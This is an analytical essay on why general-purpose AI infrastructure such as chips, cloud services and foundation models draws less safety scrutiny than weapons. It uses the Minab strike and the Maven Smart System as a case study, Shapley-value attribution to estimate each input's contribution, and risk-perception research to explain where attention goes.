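# Why general-purpose AI infrastructure draws less safety scrutiny than visibly dangerous applications

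## What is being compared, and what counts as scrutiny

General-purpose AI infrastructure is the equipment and software that suppliers build and sell for many uses. It consists of chips, data centres, cloud services (computing that customers rent over a network) and foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Armed forces buy it, as do banks and universities. A common complaint about military AI is that weapons draw protest, treaty talks and special reviews, while the infrastructure that helps them work is treated as ordinary office technology.

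The complaint that general-purpose AI infrastructure draws too little scrutiny may be wrong, or only partly right. Disputes over foundation model contracts made the front pages in 2026, governments have long controlled chip exports, and there is a serious argument that infrastructure should get lighter scrutiny. Testing the complaint first requires defining what is being compared, and a single air strike shows most of what belongs on each side.

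### One strike and its suppliers

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that Iranian state media gave a figure of 168 and that there is no final accounting. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) responded to press reports of a preliminary US military finding that the weapon was an American Tomahawk and the targeting data was out of date. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released the results of its inquiry.

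A Tomahawk missile has one purpose, and people choose its target. In this campaign, they used the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. Maven is a decision support system, software that informs or recommends military decisions but leaves the final one to a person. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications. Officers then plan strikes by clicking and dragging inside one program, which can suggest targets and help rank the ways of hitting them, down to fuel and munitions, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

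Accounts differ on how much the software was to blame for the error. Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the bombing, blamed human analysts. They thought the compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets for years, and that nobody had compared old satellite photographs with new ones that showed a wall and a separate entrance. Bloomberg's reporters later spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's review. According to EconoTimes' summary of their findings, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven then included it in the sites it recommended for the first day, and some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

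In both accounts, the root cause was an outdated record. The later account probably deserves more weight because its sources were closer to the inquiry, though they too are unnamed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that also draws on Bloomberg, adds that an analyst spotted the changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database. According to the article, Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data".

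Maven uses a foundation model, Anthropic's Claude, which Albergotti says scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, described Claude as embedded in a system that suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. These accounts are consistent if Claude reads the documents and Maven ranks the targets. Outsiders cannot check whether the work is divided this way, or whether Claude ever processed a document about Minab.

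A model needs infrastructure to run on. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, includes a table of US projects and dates Claude's arrival in a cloud for classified work, through Amazon Web Services and Palantir, to November 2024. That cloud is the most likely place for Maven's Claude to run, although the link to this strike is an inference. The cloud service relies on data centres and chips. As far as is known, nobody has reported whose chips were used.

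### What the buyer receives

The suppliers in that chain sell under four kinds of contract, and the buyer gets something different from each:

- A weapons contract delivers objects that destroy things, in a stated number and with a known range and warhead. The seller knows the end use, what the customer will finally do with the product, on the day of signing.
- A cloud contract delivers computation, storage and networking by the hour or the gigabyte, with extras such as security tools and services for deploying models. One account can run payroll in the morning and sort drone footage in the afternoon.
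- A compute contract delivers processing power itself, either as chips or as reserved room in a data centre. The buyer decides what to run, and the seller may never learn.
- A foundation-model contract delivers access to a model, often through another company's cloud, together with the seller's rules of use and its later updates.

The last of these is unusual among infrastructure contracts because the seller keeps some control after delivery. A missile maker has no comparable control over missiles it has already delivered. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats the seller's control as a risk to the buyer, because a vendor that changes its policy, updates the model or withdraws the service also changes what a military can do.

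A general-purpose AI product can be bought for a specific purpose. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* records that in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office engaged Anthropic, Google and xAI to build systems for planning, targeting and secure command. The purpose was explicitly military from the start, although the product was general. A fair comparison therefore has to record both the buyer's stated purpose and the product's range of uses.

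Maven has features of both an application and infrastructure. It began as a tool for a narrow task. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year contract in 2024 opened it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The same month, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Maven has been turning from targeting software into infrastructure, and a review that suited its earlier use may not cover its wider one.

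Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people in such debates should avoid the word "AI" as far as possible and name the particular system, because a sound criticism of one kind of system often fails against another. For example, an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Maven does not do that, and in Bloomberg's account it informed a human process. Objections to machines that kill unsupervised therefore don't apply to Maven, but objections to tired staff approving a machine's list in minutes do.

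### Counting scrutiny

Safety scrutiny is examination of whether a system could cause serious harm. Stated like that, the term is too loose to compare a missile with a server, since anyone can say that a favourite worry gets too little attention. Five things can be counted, at least roughly:

- Mandatory reviews, where a law or a department's own rules require somebody to examine a system before purchase or use, or an incident afterwards.
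- Laws and treaty talks that name the technology.
- Employee protest, such as the opposition among Google's staff in 2018 to the company's work on Project Maven, which comes up in RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute of that name.
- Press investigations.
- Public disclosure of contracts, test results or the findings of inquiries.

Minab scores high on some of these and low on others. There were many press investigations. AP (2026) reconstructed the strike in July without the Pentagon's help, and Bloomberg followed. In November *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary to ask how far the military had used AI in the strikes. Official review and disclosure went badly. CNN's *US military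 hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) described an inquiry that had sat with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard intelligence review. In October, according to EconoTimes, one congressman asked for a publication date and Bloomberg reported that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

Most of this attention came after the deaths, and much of it concerned the target and the strike. Very little concerned the decision to buy the software. Military lawyers who go through a target list, as Albergotti's sources said they do, are scrutinising a use of Maven, not asking whether a hundred thousand people should have it or what it does with an outdated record. A count of reviews should therefore include what each one examined and when.

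The comparison also needs a denominator. A ratio of ten weapons investigations to two cloud-service investigations would mean little without knowing how many contracts of each kind exist, what they cost and how much they let the buyer do. A count doesn't measure the quality of scrutiny either, since a mandatory review can be a form that someone signs without reading.

Plenty of attention to infrastructure has nothing to do with safety in this sense. One test is whether the objection would still apply if the system could hurt nobody. A complaint about a data centre's electricity bill would, because servers running only payroll software use electricity too. So would a complaint about price. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, points out that applications built around one model are costly to move to another, which is a concern about competition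 because it entrenches the big providers. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, was talking about rivalry between states when he argued, in remarks reported by Al-Monitor (2026), that the West must have capabilities the rest of the world lacks.

In some cases, only part of the dispute counts as safety scrutiny. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* traces the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to a disagreement over its model's guardrails on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The argument about guardrails counts as safety scrutiny, but the Pentagon's fear of losing a supplier does not, even though the same news stories covered both.

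### Vividness and capability contribution

Vividness is how concrete, emotionally charged and easy to picture a harm is. It depends on the observer, and psychologists study it with surveys. Capability contribution is how much more a buyer can do with a technology than without it, judged against the buyer's next-best alternative.

Suppose an army buys a handful of armed drones that pick their own targets, and a program that lets every headquarters draw up a strike list in minutes instead of hours. The drones are easy to picture and fear, but they let the army do almost nothing new, because they guard a base that crewed guns already cover. The program changes how much the whole force can attempt in a day, even though it looks like any other software with maps and menus.

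The drones are invented, but the program is fairly close to Maven. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and Albergotti likened it to an app for ordering takeaway food. O'Connor reported that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war.

A technology can add a great deal while any one seller of it adds little, because the buyer could go to another seller. This replaceability affects how much responsibility a particular supplier bears. The table in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* lists an OpenAI model as cleared for classified use through Microsoft's cloud in January 2025, two months after Claude, so the Pentagon had at least a nominal second supplier.

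Capability is also distinct from both harm and success. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A tool that enables more strikes creates more chances for error, but the number of errors depends on how people use the time it saves.

### Four explanations

If scrutiny depended on how much something contributes to capability, the program would get more of it than the drones. The complaint about infrastructure is that scrutiny doesn't work this way. There are at least four reasons why that might be so, and they lead to different expectations.

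| Attention follows | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness | Scrutiny of a dull product jumps once people connect it with a harm they can picture, and fades with the images | Long, steady safety scrutiny of a product with no pictured harm |
| Closeness to the harm | Scrutiny falls at each step from munition to targeting software, model, cloud and chips | A distant supplier draws more scrutiny than a nearer one |
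| What outsiders can find out | Scrutiny rises after leaks, published contracts and satellite images, whatever the product | A well-documented contract that nobody examines |
| Organised interests | Scrutiny gathers where a campaign, workforce, political party or rival firm takes up the cause | Scrutiny that grows with no group behind it |

The Minab case can't show which of these explanations is right, because it fits all of them. The Tomahawk is the most vivid item in the chain and the closest to the deaths, and reporters could name it within two weeks. The chips are the least vivid, the furthest from the deaths, and the hardest to identify.

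The middle is more informative. Claude sits a step further from the strike than Maven, so it should have drawn less attention if closeness to the strike determined attention. Yet Albergotti found that critics were quick to suspect AI partly because of earlier reports about Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president and Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon. Information and organised interests seem to explain this. Vividness could also explain it, since millions of people have used a chatbot and few have seen a targeting screen. Al-Monitor noted that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, which leaves reporters to write about whatever they can see.

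No single dataset measures the gap. Such a dataset would have to list military contracts by type, with the reviews, protests, articles and disclosures each one drew, and many of the contracts are secret. The evidence has to come instead from surveys of how people judge risk, the history of campaigns and treaty talks, the text of laws and procurement rules, and the record of particular contracts. Each source has its own bias. Surveys seldom ask about procurement. Contract histories favour deals that somebody leaked or fought over, so they probably overstate how much notice infrastructure gets. Legal texts show what a review must cover but not whether anyone carried it out. For example, the Pentagon employed specialists in preventing civilian harm, but according to Bloomberg none of them assessed the Minab site before the missiles hit it.

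## How much cloud, chips and models add to what a military can do

There are at least three ways to measure how much a product adds to what a military can do, and they can give very different results for the same product. A hypothetical army illustrates the differences.

Suppose an army has munitions, targeting software and a cloud service. For simplicity, the cloud service includes the chips in its data centres and the models that run on them. With munitions alone, the army can carry out 10 strikes a day. With munitions and software, it can carry out 20. With munitions and cloud but no software, it can still carry out 10, because it has nothing useful to run on the cloud. With all three it can carry out 100, and without munitions it can carry out none. The example counts only the number of strikes, so a strike on a school counts the same as one on a radar station.

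### Three measures

The simplest measure of an input's contribution is the output lost without it. Without cloud, the army carries out 20 strikes instead of 100, a loss of 80. Without software it loses 90, and without munitions it loses all 100. Each figure correctly describes the effect of removing that one input, but the figures can't be used as shares of the credit, because they add up to 270 and there are only 100 strikes to divide.

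The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a coalition's gains, gives each input a share of the output. The method adds the inputs one at a time and credits each with the output it adds. An input's share is its average credit over every possible order, and three inputs have six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Munitions add | Software adds | Cloud adds |
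|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions, software, cloud | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Munitions, cloud, software | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Software, munitions, cloud | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Software, cloud, munitions | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud, munitions, software | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Cloud, software, munitions | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 41.7 | 31.7 | 26.7 |

The general formula for the share of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

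Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that excludes *i*, s is the size of that group, and v(S) is the output the group can produce. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S are added before *i*, and the second is how much *i* adds to the group's output. Cloud adds to output only when munitions and software are both already there, which happens in two of the six orders, so its share is 80 × 1/3, or 26.7.

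Apart from rounding, the shares add up to the full 100 strikes. Equivalent inputs get equal shares, and an input that never improves the output gets zero. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), a paper on training language models in many languages, states both properties formally. However, calculating the shares requires knowing the output of every combination of inputs, including many that no army has ever fielded, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra input.

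The third measure is the output lost if one supplier withdraws and another replaces it. If a rival's cloud restores the army to 95 of its original 100 strikes a day, the loss is 5 strikes a day.

So the cloud's contribution is 80, 26.7 or 5, depending on how it is measured. A critic can correctly say that four-fifths of the strikes depend on cloud computing, and the company selling it can correctly say that its own refusal would prevent only 5 strikes in 100. The critic is describing a technology and the company is describing one seller of it, so people can argue for years about different questions in disputes such as the one over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The figure of 80 is more useful for deciding whether the technology deserves a safety review, and 5 is more useful for predicting what a boycott of one company would achieve. Neither figure settles how much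 responsibility the company bears, which is a moral and legal question.

The figure of 5 also depends on the rival being willing to sell and on the switch taking no time. If both companies refuse, the army loses 80 strikes a day, even though each could truthfully have said that its own refusal would prevent only 5. If the rival does sell, but the army spends 30 days without any cloud while its engineers move to the new one, it loses 2,400 strikes over that month and 5 a day after that.

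### Why the contribution arrives late

In the example, cloud is worthless until the army has software to run on it. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described technologies like this, which they called general-purpose technologies. These technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, spread through many industries and keep improving for a long time. They also make innovation more worthwhile for the industries that use them, and much of the benefit comes from those later innovations.

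Reorganizing work around a new technology takes time. American factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came decades later, in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the theory to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021), with electricity as their main case. They argued that general-purpose technologies affect military power broadly, slowly and often indirectly, and that they favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. In later work on the rise of great powers, Ding argued that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it first.

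If this is right, the timing of reviews matters greatly. A missile adds most of its military capability on the day the army receives it, while a cloud contract may add almost nothing at signing and a great deal five years later, after the buyer has built software and changed its procedures. A reviewer who looks only at the purchase will therefore tend to underestimate what the contract adds. Project Maven fits this pattern reasonably well, since the Pentagon founded it in 2017 and it became central to a large air campaign only in 2026.

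The theory is hard to refute, though, because it allows for long delays. A cloud contract that had added nothing after five years would fit it just as well as one that had transformed an army, so the theory can't replace measuring what such contracts add.

### What Maven added to one targeting cell

The best-known measurement comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Between June 2023 and February 2024, the CSET team interviewed soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one of the corps' exercises. The corps had been developing its version of the Maven Smart System through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. Units start with simulations, then find, check and rank targets, and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets.

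The corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

The hundredfold reduction in staff doesn't come from a controlled comparison. One cell worked in a war and the other in exercises, and satellites and communications improved over the two decades between them. Probasco gives no figures for the performance that the corps matched, and left out details of the system because it was in operational use. The study also doesn't establish that the two head counts cover the same jobs. The comparison is good evidence that a small team with Maven can do work that once took a very large one, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

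The figure also covers many inputs at once. Maven gave army fire-support staff easy access to military and commercial satellite images, which they had lacked before, and it highlighted objects for analysts and passed requests along the chain of command. At least 21 companies took part, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Palantir. The study reports the combined output of all these inputs and compares it with that of an army from 2003. It doesn't report what the corps could have done with Maven but no commercial cloud, or with the cloud and different software. A full Shapley calculation for 21 companies would need the output of about 2.1 million combinations.

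Later evidence supports the same conclusion, but it is no easier to separate the contribution of cloud, chips and models from other factors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that US forces struck ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as had been possible before Maven. CSIS doesn't explain how it calculated the pre-Maven figure. The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were in range and how many targets analysts had prepared before the war.

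The closest thing to separate figures comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom the journalist Katrina Manson interviewed for a book on Project Maven. According to CSIS, the official credited computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and large language models with a further fivefold increase. The combined increase would be fiftyfold if the gains multiply, but it is unclear whether they do or which stages of targeting the official meant. The estimate is weak evidence because it comes from one unnamed person, particularly one who works for an agency that produces the computer-vision models.

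Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that before these tools, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all of the gathering, each analyst could in principle do about 33 times as much analysis, which explains how gains of this size could arise. The real gain would be smaller, because people still have to check what the software finds.

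Maven also offers some evidence that cloud providers are replaceable. Probasco's interviewees confirmed that the programme sometimes gave two providers the same task to see which approach worked better. An army that already uses two providers can lose one with fairly little disruption.

The language model was much harder to replace. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Claude had supplied Maven's language abilities from the start. After the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026, under-secretary Emil Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to classified systems took a lot of work. President Trump's order to stop using Claude gave agencies six months. By the time CSIS wrote, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had agreed to supply models for classified networks, but it was unclear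 which would work inside Maven. The second supplier that the Pentagon nominally had from January 2025 was therefore not a ready substitute. Suddenly withdrawing Claude would probably have caused a large loss for some months and a small one after that, as in the invented army's 30 days without cloud.

### Compute's share of AI progress

Chips contribute less directly to a strike, and nobody has measured their effect on a targeting cell. But part of what a model adds to a military comes from the chips that trained it, and researchers have tried to estimate how much of the improvement in AI models comes from compute and how much from better algorithms and data.

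Compute has grown about fivefold a year for the models that use the most, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Algorithms have improved too. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language-model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Using Shapley values, they estimated that 60–95 per cent of the improvement came from larger models and datasets, which more compute makes possible, and 5–40 per cent from algorithms. The ranges are wide partly because developers tended to introduce better algorithms and bigger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

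Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80–90 per cent of performance among the best models of the day, but only 32 per cent of the variation across all 809.

The best models improved mainly because their developers used more compute, by a factor of about 5,000 over the period, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. Among less capable models, a developer's own methods and the peculiarities of each model mattered much more. Even within a single company, some models turned compute into performance about 40 times as efficiently as others.

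All of these shares depend on the assumption that compute and algorithms can be separated, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt it. The researchers trained small models of two designs: the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The better algorithm therefore gives a bigger advantage to a developer with more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that two changes whose benefit grows with compute in this way account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. If so, compute and algorithms resemble the cloud and the software in the invented army, where each adds little without the other and the credit each gets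 depends heavily on which is added first.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from a group that studies AI trends, notes that their estimate extrapolates from experiments at least five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the results were applied. The post argues that better data explains much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models on combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer model designs by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han add that the design work may have mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't capture.

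The estimates may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published on how well its base models predict the company's own code. Since early 2026, the prediction error has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. The error figures alone aren't enough to tell whether chips, algorithms or data caused the change, but estimates of how much each contributes may no longer hold if they are based on earlier models.

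A military that insists on the best model available depends heavily on the few companies with the most compute, but it depends on them much less if it only needs a model to summarise intelligence reports as well as last year's did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a training job that needs 10,000 chips today would need 625 in a year and about 39 in two. Epoch AI's post gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Even at the low end of that range, the number of companies able to supply a given capability should grow quickly.

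These figures cover the compute for training a model. Running a model for a hundred thousand users also takes chips, and a military that waits for better algorithms to reduce training compute will still need them.

### Do organisations and data matter more?

Some would object that this gives technology too much credit, and that an army's organisation and the quality of its data are what count. Probasco lends this some support, calling Maven "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". Senior officers protected the project and judged it by the efficiency of targeting, not by software milestones. Flexible contracts let managers add and drop companies. Developers worked in 90-day cycles tied to exercises, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers, some of whom had at first thought the software didn't work.

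Data problems are just as serious. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn commanders that AI systems tend to fail in conditions unlike those in their training data. For example, a model that learns to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia. They add that users are easily tempted to apply large language models to tasks they haven't been tested on. More computing power would not have corrected the outdated record in the Minab case, and it may have helped the error reach a strike list sooner.

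One way to test the objection is to ask what good organisation can achieve without the technology. The 2003 targeting cell, a fair example, did very well with more than 2,000 people, so an army can replace software with staff up to a point. Reviewing satellite images is beyond that point. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up with that one company's satellites would take about 31,000 analysts working every day, which no reorganisation makes practical.

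The opposite test would be to give the same software and cloud to units that are organised differently and see how much their results differ. The CSET study can't do this because it describes only one corps, which was chosen for its success. Maven's spread to more than 100,000 users makes such a comparison possible, if the Pentagon collects and publishes the results.

An invented army helps to show why it is a mistake to ask whether cloud or staff procedures matter more, since the value of each depends on the other. With the necessary munitions, software and cloud, this army can carry out 100 strikes a day using new staff procedures but only 30 using its old ones. Without cloud, it manages 20 under either set of procedures. The new procedures therefore add 70 strikes a day if the army has cloud and none if it doesn't. Cloud adds 80 strikes a day under the new procedures and 10 under the old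 ones.

The objection is therefore right that nobody should credit the cloud or the model with the whole hundredfold saving in staff. That doesn't make the technology a minor factor, because the organisational changes produce their benefits largely through it. But it does mean that neither a seller nor a regulator can work out the technology's contribution from the product alone. The same cloud contract could add 10 strikes a day for one army and 80 for another, or 10 in the year it is signed and 80 a few years later.

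## How dread and ease of imagining shape judgments of risk

Hardly anyone judges a military technology by calculating how many strikes a day it adds. Psychologists have been studying how people judge danger since the 1970s, and their work provides most of the support for the idea that attention follows vividness. They found that people fear some kinds of death far more than others, and that a danger seems common when examples of it come easily to mind. But they asked about hazards such as skiing and nuclear power, so applying their findings to a cloud contract requires several further inferences.

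### How psychologists measure dread

Cars kill many more people than nuclear power stations do, yet nuclear power frightens people more. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tried to find out why by having people describe hazards in detail as well as rank them. Researchers call the approach the psychometric paradigm, and it has four steps:

1. Participants take a list of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, skiing and food colouring. The first participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some judge the risk of dying from each item, giving the least risky a 10 and scoring the rest in proportion. Others judge benefits in the same way.
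2. Everyone decides whether each risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, how many times safer the activity would have to be.
3. Everyone rates each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales: how voluntary the risk is, how immediate, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists do, how far skill or care can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it at gut level, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.
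4. The researchers average the ratings and run a factor analysis, which looks for scales that rise and fall together.

Hazards that seem to kill many people at once, for instance, also tend to score high on dread and fatality, so one underlying score can stand in for three. With two underlying scores, the average rating of hazard *i* on scale *j* is:

zᵢⱼ = aⱼDᵢ + bⱼUᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Dᵢ and Uᵢ are the hazard's positions on the two factors, aⱼ and bⱼ measure how closely the scale follows each factor, and eᵢⱼ is what the factors don't explain. Fischhoff's group named the first factor dread risk, which combined catastrophe, fatality and gut-level dread. The second, unknown risk, combined novelty, delay, involuntary exposure and poor knowledge. In later studies, lack of control was also part of dread risk.

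For *Rating the Risks*, the same researchers also surveyed students, members of a local club and professional risk experts. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts put it 20th. X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, ranked 22nd among League members and 7th among the experts. The experts' judgments closely followed the number of deaths each item causes in a year. League members' and students' judgments depended on dread, lethality and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Together, these ratings predicted their risk judgments almost perfectly.

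Imagined disasters account for much of the gap. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. Official reviewers later concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty, so the precise size of the public's error was unclear.

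In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risks reduced and strictly regulated. These preferences were less closely related to how unfamiliar the hazard was.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the original study online in 2013 with 83 Americans. The ranking of risks had hardly changed in 35 years, and dread had become more influential.

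One item on the list, electric power, is itself general-purpose infrastructure. Participants in 2013 gave it the highest benefit score of all 30 items, 86, and a risk score of only 33, even though they had been told to count harms along the supply chain, such as the deaths of coal miners. They rated nuclear power, one source of that electricity, about twice as risky, at 64, and handguns at 77. The complaint about cloud services and weapons concerns a similar gap between general-purpose infrastructure and something visibly dangerous connected to it.

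The figures for how much safer people wanted things to be fit Slovic's finding less well. Participants who had judged risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer and nuclear power only 2.5 times safer. They also wanted skiing to be 12.1 times safer, which suggests that some of them found the question hard to answer. The sample is too small to overturn Slovic's finding, but these figures are a reason not to treat a dread score as a direct measure of how much regulation people want.

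### What comes to mind

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works well enough, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It misleads when a film or a recent disaster makes an event easy to remember regardless of how common it is.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises the best-known test, a 1978 study led by Sarah Lichtenstein. Students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They generally knew which causes were very common and which very rare, but overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide killed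 about as many as stroke, when stroke killed 11 times as many. The overestimated causes tended to be dramatic, while the underestimated ones killed people one at a time and were also common in non-fatal form.

Newspapers had the same bias. Two American papers on opposite coasts published about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of the number of deaths correlated at about 0.70 with the number the papers reported. Controlling for the true death rates raised the correlation to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues were cautious about claiming that the coverage shaped people's estimates, since editors may print what readers already think important.

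Discussing a harm can make it easy to imagine, even if it has never happened. Biologists who raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s soon regretted it, because public discussion made the hypothetical dangers seem real. Real disasters can also fade from mind. Purchases of earthquake insurance jumped after a quake and then fell steadily.

An experiment about cars that won't start is more relevant to infrastructure. Participants saw a diagram of possible causes, such as the battery, fuel, ignition and mischief, with a final branch for all other problems. For some participants, three of the main branches were left out. Had they noticed the gap, they should have moved the share of failures belonging to the missing branches to "other", raising it from about 8 per cent to 47 per cent in one version, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years'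 experience did almost as badly.

A reviewer whose form lists the warhead, the guidance system and the operator could likewise underestimate the risk of failure from the database and cloud service behind them, because those aren't on the form. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has run the experiment with weapons reviewers. The mistake doesn't depend on fear or a vivid image, and experts are almost as prone to it as novices.

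People can also overlook a risk when they judge it in small parts. Slovic and colleagues calculated that a single car journey in the United States carried a one in 3.5 million chance of a fatal accident, which makes a seat belt seem hardly worth wearing. Over 50 years and 40,000 journeys, the chance of dying was about 1 per cent. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure favoured seat belts more. A cloud or model contract also covers a very large number of small uses, and someone who judges each use separately may never consider their combined risk.

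### Feelings and small probabilities

Slovic and others later gave emotion a larger role. They proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their general feeling about it, which they called the affect heuristic. People tend to see riskier technologies as less beneficial, even though dangerous technologies are often useful, since few people would tolerate one that was dangerous and useless. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested the heuristic in 2000 and found that time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, strengthened this inverse relationship between judged risk and judged benefit. In a second experiment, participants who learned that a technology such as nuclear power was highly beneficial often lowered their estimate of its risk, although they had learned nothing about its risk.

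If this holds for office software, a cloud service should seem safe to people simply because they use it every day and like it.

Strong feelings also make people less sensitive to odds, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1 per cent chance and $10 for a 99 per cent chance. For a possible $20 loss, the typical answers were $1 and $18. The higher probability raised the amount people would pay by less than half for the shock, but 18-fold for the loss of money.

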